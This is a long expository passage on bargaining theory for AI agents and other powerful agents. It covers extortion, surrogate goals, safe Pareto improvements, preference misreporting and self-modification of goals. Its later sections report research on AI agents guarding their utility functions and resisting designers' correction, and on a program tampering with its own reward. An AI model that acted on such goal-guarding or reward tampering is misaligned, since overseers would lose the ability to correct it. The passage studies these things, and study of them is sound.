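Whatever makes promises believable can make threats believable too. Schelling's extortionist has no reason to carry out his threat once the victim has refused, but if others can read a program's code, they may have no doubt that it will carry out its threat. So agents who can make binding deals about galaxies may also be able to extort galaxies from each other.

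### Threats and offers

A threat makes things worse for the victim unless the victim concedes something, but people disagree about the baseline for "worse". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a world in which the other agent was absent. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources, which she'll spend on things he doesn't value. Whether he complies or refuses, he would have been better off without her. He could have declined an ordinary offer from her and lost nothing.

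This test gives a disputable answer when the harm is not aimed at anyone. Suppose Ben keeps billions of animals in misery because that way of running his galaxies uses the fewest resources, and he proposes to stop if Ada gives him five of her galaxies. Without Ben these animals wouldn't exist, so by Forethought's test he is threatening her. But he would treat them the same way if Ada didn't exist, so his proposal is an offer if the test is what he would do with nobody to bargain with, much like Paul's agreement to give up meat. It would be a threat by both tests only if he had started the practice in order to get something for stopping.

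The two tests also give different results when someone proposes to withdraw help. Suppose Ben has long run a shield that protects 20 of Ada's 50 galaxies from a natural hazard. He loses nothing by running it, but he now says he will switch it off unless she pays. Ada would never have had the shield without him, so by Forethought's test this is an offer. But Ben's only reason to switch it off is to pressure her, so by the other test it is a threat.

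### What threats could cost

Forethought argues that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. On some moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose a galaxy full of torment is 100 times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. If one galaxy in 100 is used to carry out threats and the other 99 flourish, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone who weighs good and bad equally could reach the same result if a given amount of energy produces far more suffering than happiness.

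The problem also arises for views that limit how much good there can be and count good and bad separately. Suppose ten flourishing galaxies are enough to reach the limit on good. The next 89 then add nothing, but each galaxy of torment still counts in full. If the view also limits the bad, a very large civilisation will probably reach both limits, and Forethought concludes that the future would then have no positive value overall. Views that add good and bad together before applying a limit, and don't weigh bad things more heavily, are much less sensitive to a few threats that are carried out.

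Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. An agent that cares about strangers is easy to threaten, since an extortionist can threaten to harm anyone, and such an agent may also have moral objections to making threats itself. Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources this way. It thinks preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, but it isn't sure a legal system could do so reliably while remaining stable and acceptable to everyone. Little research on the subject has been published, partly because people fear that spreading knowledge of it will make threats more common.

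### A rule that rewards the power to harm

Some bargaining rules make extortion profitable even when both sides follow them perfectly. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a writer who uses the pseudonym Diffractor discusses one of these, the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It applies to agents who can pay each other. Each gets half of the largest total they could achieve together, plus half of the value of an imaginary contest in which each tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Ben therefore gets

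½ max(uA + uB) + ½v,

where v is the value to him of the contest over uB − uA. Ada gets the same first term minus ½v.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have linear values and 50 galaxies, and Ben has a weapon. If he fires it, he loses 1 galaxy and Ada loses 21. The best total is 100 galaxies. In the contest, the difference between them is 0 if Ben holds fire and 49 − 29 = 20 if he shoots. The rule therefore gives Ben half the best total plus half of that 20, which is 50 + 10 = 60 galaxies, and leaves Ada with 40, although he never fires.

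The same numbers come from imagining that each side announces what it will do if talks fail. Ben announces that he will fire, which would leave him with 49 galaxies and Ada with 29. An agreement saves the other 22, and they share these equally. Firing would gain Ben nothing and lose him a galaxy, so he announces it only to improve his terms.

Ben gains half the difference between the harm his weapon can do and what he would lose by firing it. If the weapon could make Ada lose 41 galaxies, he would get 70. Each side therefore has a reason to invent more harmful weapons. If Ada builds one like Ben's, they return to an equal split, minus whatever both have spent on weapons.

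Diffractor traces the problem to one of the rule's axioms, which requires that an agent never lose by gaining more options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If Ada's car has never had a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone gives her a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option hurts her. Similarly, it might be sensible to pay someone who was locked into firing a weapon through no choice of his own, but that doesn't justify paying someone who could hold fire.

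Under Diffractor's first alternative, each side's plan for what to do if talks fail must be its best response to the other's plan, so Ben can't threaten to fire when firing would lose him a galaxy. Failed talks would then leave each side with 50 galaxies, and Ada gives up nothing.

There may be several such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. Ben doesn't care whether the shield is on or off, so either could be his fallback. If it is on, they keep 50 galaxies each, and if it is off, he gets 60. The problem gets worse with more than two agents, because the value of a coalition depends on what everyone outside it is doing. A commenter also doubts that threats to fire are as empty as this rule assumes. An agent that could choose its whole policy in advance might commit to firing if talks fail, because the commitment earns it more.

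A second proposal by Diffractor, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), gives a single answer in both cases. An imaginary coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action and may pay the second to depart from its best reply. The second mover keeps whatever the first couldn't extract, and each side's share is the average over the two orders. Firing doesn't let Ben extract more when he moves first, because it reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces what Ada could get by refusing to cooperate.

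| What Ben can do to Ada | Ben's galaxies under the CoCo value | With a best-response fallback | Under ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire a weapon that costs her 21 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| fire a weapon that costs her 41 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| switch off a shield that saves her 20 | 60 | 50 to 60 | 50 |

The last row shows a drawback of ROSE. Ben gains nothing from building a shield worth 20 galaxies to Ada, so he has little reason to build one unless she compensates him in advance. An agent who could help others enormously without losing anything would also get almost nothing for it.

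ROSE doesn't stop every threat either. Suppose Ben can set his weapon to fire only if Ada refuses to hand over ten galaxies. If he moves first, he sets it, her best reply is to hand them over, and he ends up with 60. If she moves first and keeps her galaxies, his best reply is not to fire, and he ends up with 50. His average is 55, and it would still be 55 if the weapon were twice as powerful, because his gain depends on the concession he demands and not on how much he could hurt her.

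### A goal for threats to aim at

These rules help only if both sides accept them, whereas an agent can adopt a surrogate goal as a defence on its own. Caspar Oesterheld thought of surrogate goals in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named them in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

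In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about survival, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, she adds a term V to her utility function U, so that she actually cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If he would rather not commit murder, and she is just as likely to pay, he has good reason to switch. If she then refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a harmless metal sphere instead of killing her.

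Alice may still give in, because the sphere would be terrible by her new values. The change protects her original values only from threats that Bob carries out. Suppose she gives in to seven threats in ten, losing 10 each time, and loses 40 each time she refuses. She then loses an average of 7 + 12, or 19, per threat. If Bob threatens her with the sphere instead, she loses only the 7 by her original values. But if the new goal made threats so convenient that she received three times as many, she would lose 21 where she used to lose 19, and would have done better to keep her original goals.

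Baumann therefore thinks that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, extortionists may punish agents for adopting it by targeting what those agents originally cared about. Keeping this balance is difficult because circumstances change. For example, better mining might make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries might use up all the platinum.

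The new goal also must not interfere with Alice's old ones. A platinum sphere of that exact size hardly ever appears by accident, so she won't need to spend much time preventing them. She could also care about spheres only when someone makes one as a threat, but she would then need to recognise threats reliably, and as Ben's shield shows, it isn't always clear what counts as one. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could target both her old and new goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even with the sphere, he might raise the stakes by threatening both to make it and to kill her. Baumann suggests that Alice treat larger spheres as worse, without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a larger sphere instead.

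Surrogate goals are harder to use when one threat affects several people. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts an unrelated surrogate goal, Bob may go back to threatening her life because that pressures all of them at once. To prevent this, they would have to coordinate on surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original ones.

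### Making the new goal credible

Bob chooses what to threaten based on what he *believes* Alice cares about. She might therefore pretend to care about spheres and then ignore his threats to make them, but if he realizes she is pretending, he will threaten her life. He will also threaten her life if she really changes but he thinks she is pretending. In that case she is no worse off than before the change, because she values her life as much as she did then.

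Once Alice has changed, she has a strong reason to keep the change secret, since anyone who knows she dreads spheres can extort money from her. It is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann expects AI systems to have less trouble with this, for two reasons. A threatener might simulate them accurately enough to verify their goals, and developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

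Yudkowsky objects that such a goal would not last. The new Alice sincerely dreads spheres, so she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect herself from them, or simply to stop caring about them. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her new goals, but admits that nobody yet knows how best to implement this. A commenter suggests choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally but is easy to prevent, so that she has a continuing reason to care about it. An agent following updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy for every situation in advance, may not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to sphere threats as if it cared about spheres.

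Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out another weakness. If an agent cares equally about its original and surrogate goals, and threats against either take the same resources to carry out, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat against the surrogate. The agent could provide a reason by resisting threats against its original goal slightly more often. But a careless threatener who missed the surrogate goal would then be more likely to meet resistance, and might carry out the original threat.

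The same researchers tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement. The first version has the company threaten to pay to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and the second has it threaten to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

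Describing the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then translates any such threat into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most.

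The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In preliminary tests, even the stronger models often gave in to pointless threats (such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. The experiments show that a model can respond to surrogate threats as intended, but they didn't test whether a threatener would choose to make them.

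### Improvements that are safe whoever would have won

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played, so the players don't have to predict who would have won. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the approach as making conflict less damaging while committing to bargain as if it were just as damaging as before.

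For example, two sides that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In Ada and Ben's earlier case, with odds of 70 to 30, a lottery saves the 20 galaxies that the war would destroy. Ada's expected share rises from 56 to 70, and Ben's from 24 to 30. But they have to agree on the odds.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to manage without that agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben are about to play Chicken, and each expects the other to swerve. Each therefore expects a payoff of 5, so neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, because its expected payoff is only 3. They can instead play the game with tokens, by writing "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and committing in advance to an outcome for each combination.

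| What they choose | Original payoffs (Ada, Ben) | Payoffs with tokens (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ada dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ada swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This changes only the scale and zero point of each side's utilities, so by Nash's reasoning the new payoffs represent the same preferences. Ada and Ben should then make the same choices as in the original game, and each of the four outcomes is at least as good for both as it was before.

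The extra utility comes from Ben conceding, an option he would never otherwise have used, which gives Ada 8 and him 0. Conceding is worse for him than swerving, but the total of 8 is higher than the 6 they get in the best of the four ordinary outcomes. When Ada dares and Ben swerves on paper, Ben concedes in the real game and Ada transfers 3 to him. When both dare on paper, they randomise in the real game, crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving.

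Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash totals 6, so Ada and Ben can't improve on all of them by paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will swerve instead of crashing and give up 24 units between them, which leaves each with −9. Before playing, they sell the outsider the right to those 24 units and share the proceeds. If each dares with a probability of one in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. At that price, the players' expected total is 6 instead of 5⅓.

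The buyer must not influence how the players act, and the players must avoid learning the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it what others expect them to do. They also have to keep their commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises whose fulfilment others can verify only afterwards.

### Choosing among the improvements

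Ada and Ben may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, because some favour her and others favour him. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that payments made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make bargaining over which one to adopt harder, since one side could take more of the gain at the other's expense.

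*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting for Ada and Ben. The first slot is worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to her and 3 to him, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and Ada and Ben both get 0. This can happen even between rational programs if each is confident enough that the other will yield.

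The solution is for each program to first work out what would happen by default. If the default is wasteful, each program lists the improvements it would accept, and a fixed rule selects one that appears on both lists. Ada's program can safely list the third slot when the alternative is no meeting, because that slot is worth more than 0 to her and gives Ben no more than he would get from the first slot, her favourite. Listing it therefore gives him no new reason to hold out against her. Her list has to depend on Ben's program, because if it always included the third slot, the rule might select that slot even when Ben would have accepted something better for her.

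Under their assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side can get at least what it would receive in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In this example, that minimum is 1 for each assistant, so they never miss the meeting. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they choose to accept more outcomes whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off. An extortionist who wants a reputation for never compromising might break the first assumption.

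The guarantee's value depends on how bad conflict would be. If Ada and Ben are dividing 100 galaxies and both get nothing when talks fail, giving every galaxy to Ben is an efficient outcome, so the guarantee gives Ada no more than she would get if talks failed. It becomes valuable if failed talks would be worse for her than giving Ben everything, for instance because Ben would carry out a threat to fill his galaxies with suffering.

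## Misreporting preferences, and procedures that limit it

These bargaining rules all need each agent's utility function as an input, and usually only the agent itself knows its own. If an agent can get a better deal by misreporting its utility function, it has a reason to do so, and the rule then divides the resources based on the false report.

### Hiding a dislike of risk

Ben can raise his share under Nash's rule from 33.3 galaxies to 50 by claiming linear values instead of his square-root ones. The lie helps him whatever Ada reports, because a side's share rises with the exponent in its reported utility function. If Ada reported an exponent of ½, for example, Ben would get 50 galaxies by reporting his values honestly and 66.7 by claiming linear ones.

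Crawford and Varian proved that when two agents divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to claim the least risk-averse utility function that the rule accepts, whatever the other agent reports. Such a claim is called a dominant strategy. If the rule accepts only linear or diminishing values, both agents claim linear ones and get 50 galaxies each. According to Gómez, Kannai (1977) found that the same strategy is dominant with several goods if everyone already knows how each agent ranks the possible bundles and only its attitude to risk is private.

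These lies waste nothing, since somebody still gets every galaxy. But Ada ends up with 16.7 fewer galaxies than she would if Ben were honest, and she can't tell the same kind of lie because her values are already linear. As Gómez notes, the closer an agent is to risk-neutral, the less it can manipulate the result.

Gómez doubts that a liar would report only linear values. Suppose Ada can also claim to enjoy risk. She can report that a fraction x of the galaxies is worth 1 − √(1 − x) to her, so that half of them are worth only 29 per cent as much as all of them. If Ben is honest, Nash's rule then gives her 75.

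In Gómez's version of the game, the agents toss a coin for everything if their reports imply that they would rather gamble than divide. Neither agent has a dominant strategy any more. Any division that gives Ada between 50 and 75 galaxies can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing only their own report. Whoever commits to a report first can choose within this range, so Ada would get 75 if she went first and Ben would get 50 if he did. Accepting only risk-averse reports favours Ben, because it leads to the division in this range that is best for him.

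Nash's rule also limits how much lies can hurt an honest agent. If both sides get nothing without a deal, it gives each at least half the utility that agent *claims* it would get from having everything. Suppose an agreement gave Ben only 40 per cent of that utility. Adding a 1 per cent chance that he gets everything would lower Ada's utility by 1 per cent and raise his by 1.5 per cent. The product of their utilities would rise, so the original agreement can't have had the largest product. If Ada honestly reports linear values, she can therefore count on the equivalent of 50 galaxies whatever Ben says.

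### Lying about which galaxies one wants

With several goods, agents can also lie about which ones they prefer. In the earlier case, Ben values each of the 10 near galaxies at 9 and each of the 90 far ones at 1/9, while Ada values every galaxy at 1. Suppose nobody owns any galaxies yet, and Nash's rule will divide them. If both agents are honest, they get the same result as they did by trading, and each receives a share they value at 90.

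Now suppose Ben claims that near galaxies are barely better than far ones. He still gets all the near ones, because Ada reports no preference for them. But those ten galaxies make up only about a tenth of the total value he reports, so the rule also gives him about 40 far ones. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the same trick under an egalitarian rule and calls it a familiar bargaining tactic, in which you play down the value of what you receive and exaggerate the value of what you give up. Ada can do this too by claiming that the near galaxies she gives up are worth almost 81 far ones each.

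| Ada says a near galaxy is worth | Ben says a near galaxy is worth | Result by Ada's real values | Result by Ben's real values |
|---|---|---|---|
| one far galaxy (true) | 81 far galaxies (true) | 90 | 90 |
| one far galaxy (true) | barely more than one | 50 | 94.4 |
| almost 81 | 81 far galaxies (true) | 94.4 | 50 |
| almost 81 | barely more than one | 10 | 10 |
| nine | nine | 90 | 90 |

Ben gains 4.4 by lying, and Ada loses 40. If both lie this way, the rule gives Ada the near galaxies and Ben the far ones, which is the opposite of what they want. Each would have done five times better with half of each kind.

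That isn't an equilibrium, since each would regret its report. Sobel found that many equilibria of this game look like the results of a market. Suppose Ada and Ben each start with half of every good and can trade at fixed prices. Each chooses the best bundle it can afford by its real preferences, asking for no more of any good than exists. If their two bundles add up to the total supply, the result is a constrained competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Sobel proved that every such result is also an equilibrium of the misreporting game, for a class of rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky.

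Both agents reach it by reporting linear utilities that match the market prices. Suppose they both say that a near galaxy is worth nine far ones. By these reports, all the galaxies together are worth 180 far ones, and Nash's rule gives each agent a bundle worth 90. Many divisions satisfy this, so in Sobel's game the agents also say how to break ties, and they can settle on near galaxies for Ben and far ones for Ada. Ben can't do better with another lie. Nash's rule guarantees Ada at least half of what she claims everything is worth, so he can never get a bundle worth more than the other half at her stated prices, and the ten near galaxies are already the best such bundle for him.

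In this example, any price between 1 and 81 far galaxies for a near one gives an equilibrium, and the price determines who gains more. Neither agent ends up worse off than with half of each kind, because either could have kept its half in the imaginary market, and no further trade could benefit both. Lying can therefore do only limited damage if the agents reach one of these equilibria. They may not, since the reports that left both with 10 were also linear, and Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria in which the reports are not linear.

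Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) extends the result to any number of agents and to every rule that, judging by the reports, wastes nothing and leaves nobody below the disagreement point. With more than two agents, the converse, that linear reports in equilibrium always lead to a market outcome, requires the extra assumption that everyone prefers having some of every good to lacking one completely. A planner could then rule out the other equilibria by accepting only linear reports. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* obtains the same market outcomes when the rule adds up everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. The choice between these rules may therefore matter less when agents lie than when they are honest.

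Kıbrıs finds something similar for shared goods such as consensium, where each person pays a personal price per unit and the prices lead everyone to want the same amount. This result is more fragile, because if even one of two agents would be happy to keep nothing for private use, they can end up at an equilibrium when both would prefer another agreement.

### Making honesty the best policy

Economists often discourage lying with payments, by charging each participant for the losses its report causes others. This is hard when the bargain covers everything there is, because nobody has outside money to pay with. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) reports that without payments, the only rules for indivisible items that waste nothing and always reward honesty are serial dictatorships, in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order.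 If Ada went first, she would take all 100 galaxies. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) shows that even when agents only state which items they like, they can manipulate Nash's rule by claiming to like more items than they do.

For divisible goods, a rule can discourage misreporting by leaving some of the goods unused instead of charging money. The Partial Allocation mechanism, from *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012), starts from Nash's division and then gives each agent only a fraction of its share. Ben's fraction is Ada's utility under that division, divided by what she would get if he weren't there. If both are honest about the near and far galaxies, the fraction is 90/100, so Ben keeps nine near galaxies, worth 81 to him. If he claims that near galaxies are barely better than far ones, his share is worth 94.4 to him, but Ada's utility falls to 50, so he keeps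 only half of it, worth about 47.

This works because Ben's final utility is now his utility under Nash's division, multiplied by Ada's and divided by a number he can't affect. So he wants the product of their real utilities to be as large as possible, and the rule maximises it if he tells the truth.

The drawback is that one near galaxy and nine far ones go to nobody. If Ada and Ben both valued every galaxy equally, half of the 100 would go to nobody. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) proves that, in general, the geometric mean of people's utilities is at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the best possible. Other mechanisms may do better, but none that makes honesty the best strategy in every case can promise everyone more than half of what Nash's division would give them. Ada and Ben also have to leave the discarded galaxies alone for good, because if they expect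 to share them out later, Ben may have a reason to lie again.

Large groups may not need to waste anything, because one person among billions can hardly change a price. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* cites Cole and Tao's finding that, under mild assumptions, the total loss from strategic reports disappears as the market grows.

### One AI that bargains for everyone

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has discussed, mainly with Wei Dai, how this problem might arise with a single powerful AI that learns what every living person wants and bargains for all of them at once. Kosoy takes the disagreement point to be everyone's death, because she assumes that without such a project somebody would build an AI that kills everybody. She thinks a reasonable bargain would give each person at least a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person likes.

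Dai asks what would happen to someone a large group wants to punish. Suppose Ada and 100 other people would each get a utility of 10 from a private utopia and 0 from death. Punishing Ada would reduce her utility to 1 and raise everyone else's to 12. Nash's rule would choose the punishment, because the 100 small gains make the product of everyone's utilities about 8 million times larger. Kosoy expects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to protect unpopular people better. Here it would still choose a lottery with a 16 per cent chance of punishing Ada.

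Kosoy then proposes bargaining in two stages. The first stage neutralises what each person wants to happen to other people, which she calls "denosing" because it removes nosy preferences. If u is a person's utility function, the AI replaces it with

Du(x, y) = the maximum of u(x, x′, y) over all x′,

where x stands for that person's own experiences, x′ for everyone else's, and y for things that nobody observes directly. In other words, the AI scores each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what this person would like them to be. The 100 people then score 12 for their own utopias whatever happens to Ada. Punishing her gains them nothing, so the first bargain gives everyone a private utopia.

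The second stage restores everyone's full preferences and uses the result of the first bargain as the new disagreement point. Ada and each of the others value the utopias at 10. Punishment would leave Ada with 1, so the AI can't choose it. The second bargain can still make changes that benefit everyone. In Kosoy's example, Alice's and Bob's utopias each contain something that the other finds very unpleasant but that the utopia's owner doesn't care much about, so the second bargain removes both. But a majority disgusted by gay sex couldn't ban it everywhere by size alone. It would have to offer the people affected something they wanted more.

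A commenter points out that some people may want experiences that contain other people. If Ben wants to experience Ada's suffering in every detail, his utopia might have to include a suffering copy of her, and the first stage wouldn't remove it. Kosoy hopes that a more rigorous version could exclude preferences about running other people's minds, but hasn't worked one out. She would also neutralise more of the preferences of anyone who really would prefer everybody's death to a world with any suffering.

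The second stage gives people a new reason to lie. Suppose Ben says his utopia needs an enormous statue that Ada finds unbearable. The first stage includes the statue in his utopia regardless of her objection, so she has to give him something in the second stage to get rid of it. He would gain in the same way if he made himself really want the statue.

### Lawyers who lie for their clients

Kosoy acknowledges that people would have reasons to misreport their preferences to the AI. She suggests giving everyone a virtual "AI lawyer" that submits whatever report serves its client best. Good liars would then have no advantage over bad ones, and nobody would need to lie to their own lawyer. But the reports would still be false, so the AI wouldn't find the bargain it would choose if it knew what people wanted.

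Clients might still lie to their lawyers. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies people who tell a learning program what they want and let it play repeatedly against another user's program. Because the programs adapt to each other, a user can change how her opponent's program plays by giving her own a false goal. In simple games with opposing interests, this often benefits her if the other user is honest, but if both users lie, they get the same utilities as if both had been honest. Kosoy's lawyers would have to anticipate how the other lawyers respond to them, so that clients could gain nothing more by lying.

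Dai objects that the lawyers have the same incentives as their clients. A lawyer can falsely claim that its client would rather die than accept certain outcomes. This removes those outcomes from the possible agreements, and the AI may then choose one that the client likes better. But if too many lawyers do this, no possible agreement is left and everybody dies.

Suppose Ada and Ben both have linear values and would rather have any share than die. Each lawyer states the smallest share its client would accept. The AI grants both minimums and divides the remaining galaxies equally, as Nash's rule would. Ben's lawyer thinks Ada's lawyer is equally likely to state any number from 0 to 80. If Ben's lawyer honestly states 0, Ben gets 30 galaxies on average. The lawyer does best by stating 33.3, which raises Ben's average to 41.7 galaxies, even counting the one-in-six chance that the stated minimums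 add up to more than 100 and everyone dies.

The lawyer keeps raising its demand until the extra risk of failure cancels the gain from a better deal. Dai compares this to a race to build AI, in which each participant ignores most of the harm its risks do to others. If a failed bargain led to something milder than death, the lawyers would lie more and talks would fail more often.

Dai concludes that the probability of everyone dying must be above zero. The argument depends on how uncertain the lawyers are about each other. If Ben's lawyer knew that Ada's would never state more than 60, its best demand would be 40 and talks would never fail. But with billions of clients, some of whom hold very unusual views, the lawyers are unlikely to match their demands so exactly. A large group makes ordinary lies about prices less harmful, but here a single excessive demand can make the bargain fail for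 everybody.

### Which remedies also stop a real change

Kosoy agrees that the lawyers aren't a very satisfactory solution and lists several alternatives. One is to use a less powerful AI to build perfect lie detectors. Another is to scan people's minds into computers and have the main AI examine the copies. Either might catch Ben if he falsely claims to have linear values, but wouldn't stop him from changing his values to make them linear. Reliable lie detection even gives him more reason to change them, because he can no longer get the same share by lying.

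Self-deception is harder to classify, and Kosoy isn't sure that a lie detector could catch it. Someone may sincerely believe that he doesn't mind risk and still refuse every gamble. Examining how a copy of his mind makes choices might reveal this. Kosoy suspects that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that much of what they say about morality is a pretence that helps them get along with others. If so, few humans could change what they really want to get a better deal, and detecting pretence would solve most of the problem. Dai didn't know this theory and asked what supports it. The theory wouldn't apply to a computer program that can rewrite its own goals.

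The AI could instead learn people's preferences from records made before anyone had a reason to distort them. Ben would then gain nothing by lying about his preferences or actually changing them, since he would get 33.3 galaxies either way. Kosoy worries that the records may not contain enough information. Ben's spending and insurance choices reveal very little about how much he would value a second galaxy. People who had honestly changed their minds would also be bound by a bargain based on their old views, and an AI system created after the cut-off would have no record.

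The AI could also start with firm expectations about human values and disbelieve claims that fall too far outside them. That would stop someone from gaining by pretending to prefer death to owning 40 galaxies, or by actually coming to prefer it. But the AI would also disbelieve anyone who had honestly held an extreme view all along. More modest lies and changes would still work. Ben, for example, needs only linear values, which are common enough in theory that an AI could hardly refuse to believe in them.

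If a rule responds only to what agents report, and no lie does better than the truth, agents have no incentive to misreport their preferences or to change them. An agent who changes gets the same resources as one who only pretends to. For example, suppose Ben comes to value near galaxies only slightly more than far ones. The Partial Allocation mechanism then gives him the same galaxies as if he had lied about changing. By his original values they are worth about 47, while he would have got 81 by staying as he was and telling the truth.

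## Changing one's own preferences to win a larger share

Most bargaining rules favor some preferences over others, so an agent that can rewrite its own preferences may be able to win a larger share by changing them. But there is a simple argument that it should nearly always keep the ones it has, because it can judge a change only by its current values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. The AI would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is very likely the one it already has.

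Omohundro concluded from this argument that almost all advanced AI systems would guard their utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which is based on his paper, he imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist and then works against what it used to want. Ben would likewise defeat his original purpose if he adopted Ada's, since all 100 galaxies would then serve hers.

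### When self-modification is harmless

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states the argument as a theorem and shows that it holds only for agents that evaluate their future in a particular way. Its example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, the program can set its own utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

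A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because it expects a perfect score forever afterwards. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change how it acts. It is indifferent to the command, so it may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how its changed self would behave. It expects that a program with a constant utility of 1 would stop trying to win at chess, so it doesn't type the command.

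When a realistic agent acts, it also chooses what its next self will be like. It values each option at

E[u₁ + γV₁(next self)],

where E means the expected value, u₁ is the utility of the next step by its original utility function, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. V₁ measures how well the next self's behaviour will turn out, again by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by its original values, in every situation it actually reaches.

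The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent picks a next self that would sometimes make worse choices. V₁ would then be lower than if the agent had stayed as it was, and the rest of the formula would be the same, so the agent would never have picked that next self. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It would resist designers who wanted to correct a badly chosen goal.

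This proof assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and it is reasonable for a program playing chess against an opponent who can't see inside it. The assumption fails when Ben can inspect Ada's goals before he makes her an offer, because the offer is one of the things she observes. Changing her utility function may then get her a better offer, which can outweigh the worse choices she'll make later.

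### When others can see the agent's goals

Omohundro allows three exceptions to his rule, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by counting the time during which that copy has the value zero. An agent with this function would change the stored copy, but nobody is likely to build such an agent. Another agent's function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to need.

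He credits the third exception to Carl Shulman. An agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when it would lose more than it gained by retaliating, and shows potential attackers its new utility function. If it only pretended to want revenge, it would have no reason to retaliate after an attack, and the attackers would know that. Once it really wants revenge, they have good reason to leave it alone. If they do, the change benefits the agent's original values without it ever having to retaliate.

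Miller and colleagues build on this case. They give three conditions that probably cover most changes of this kind:

- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
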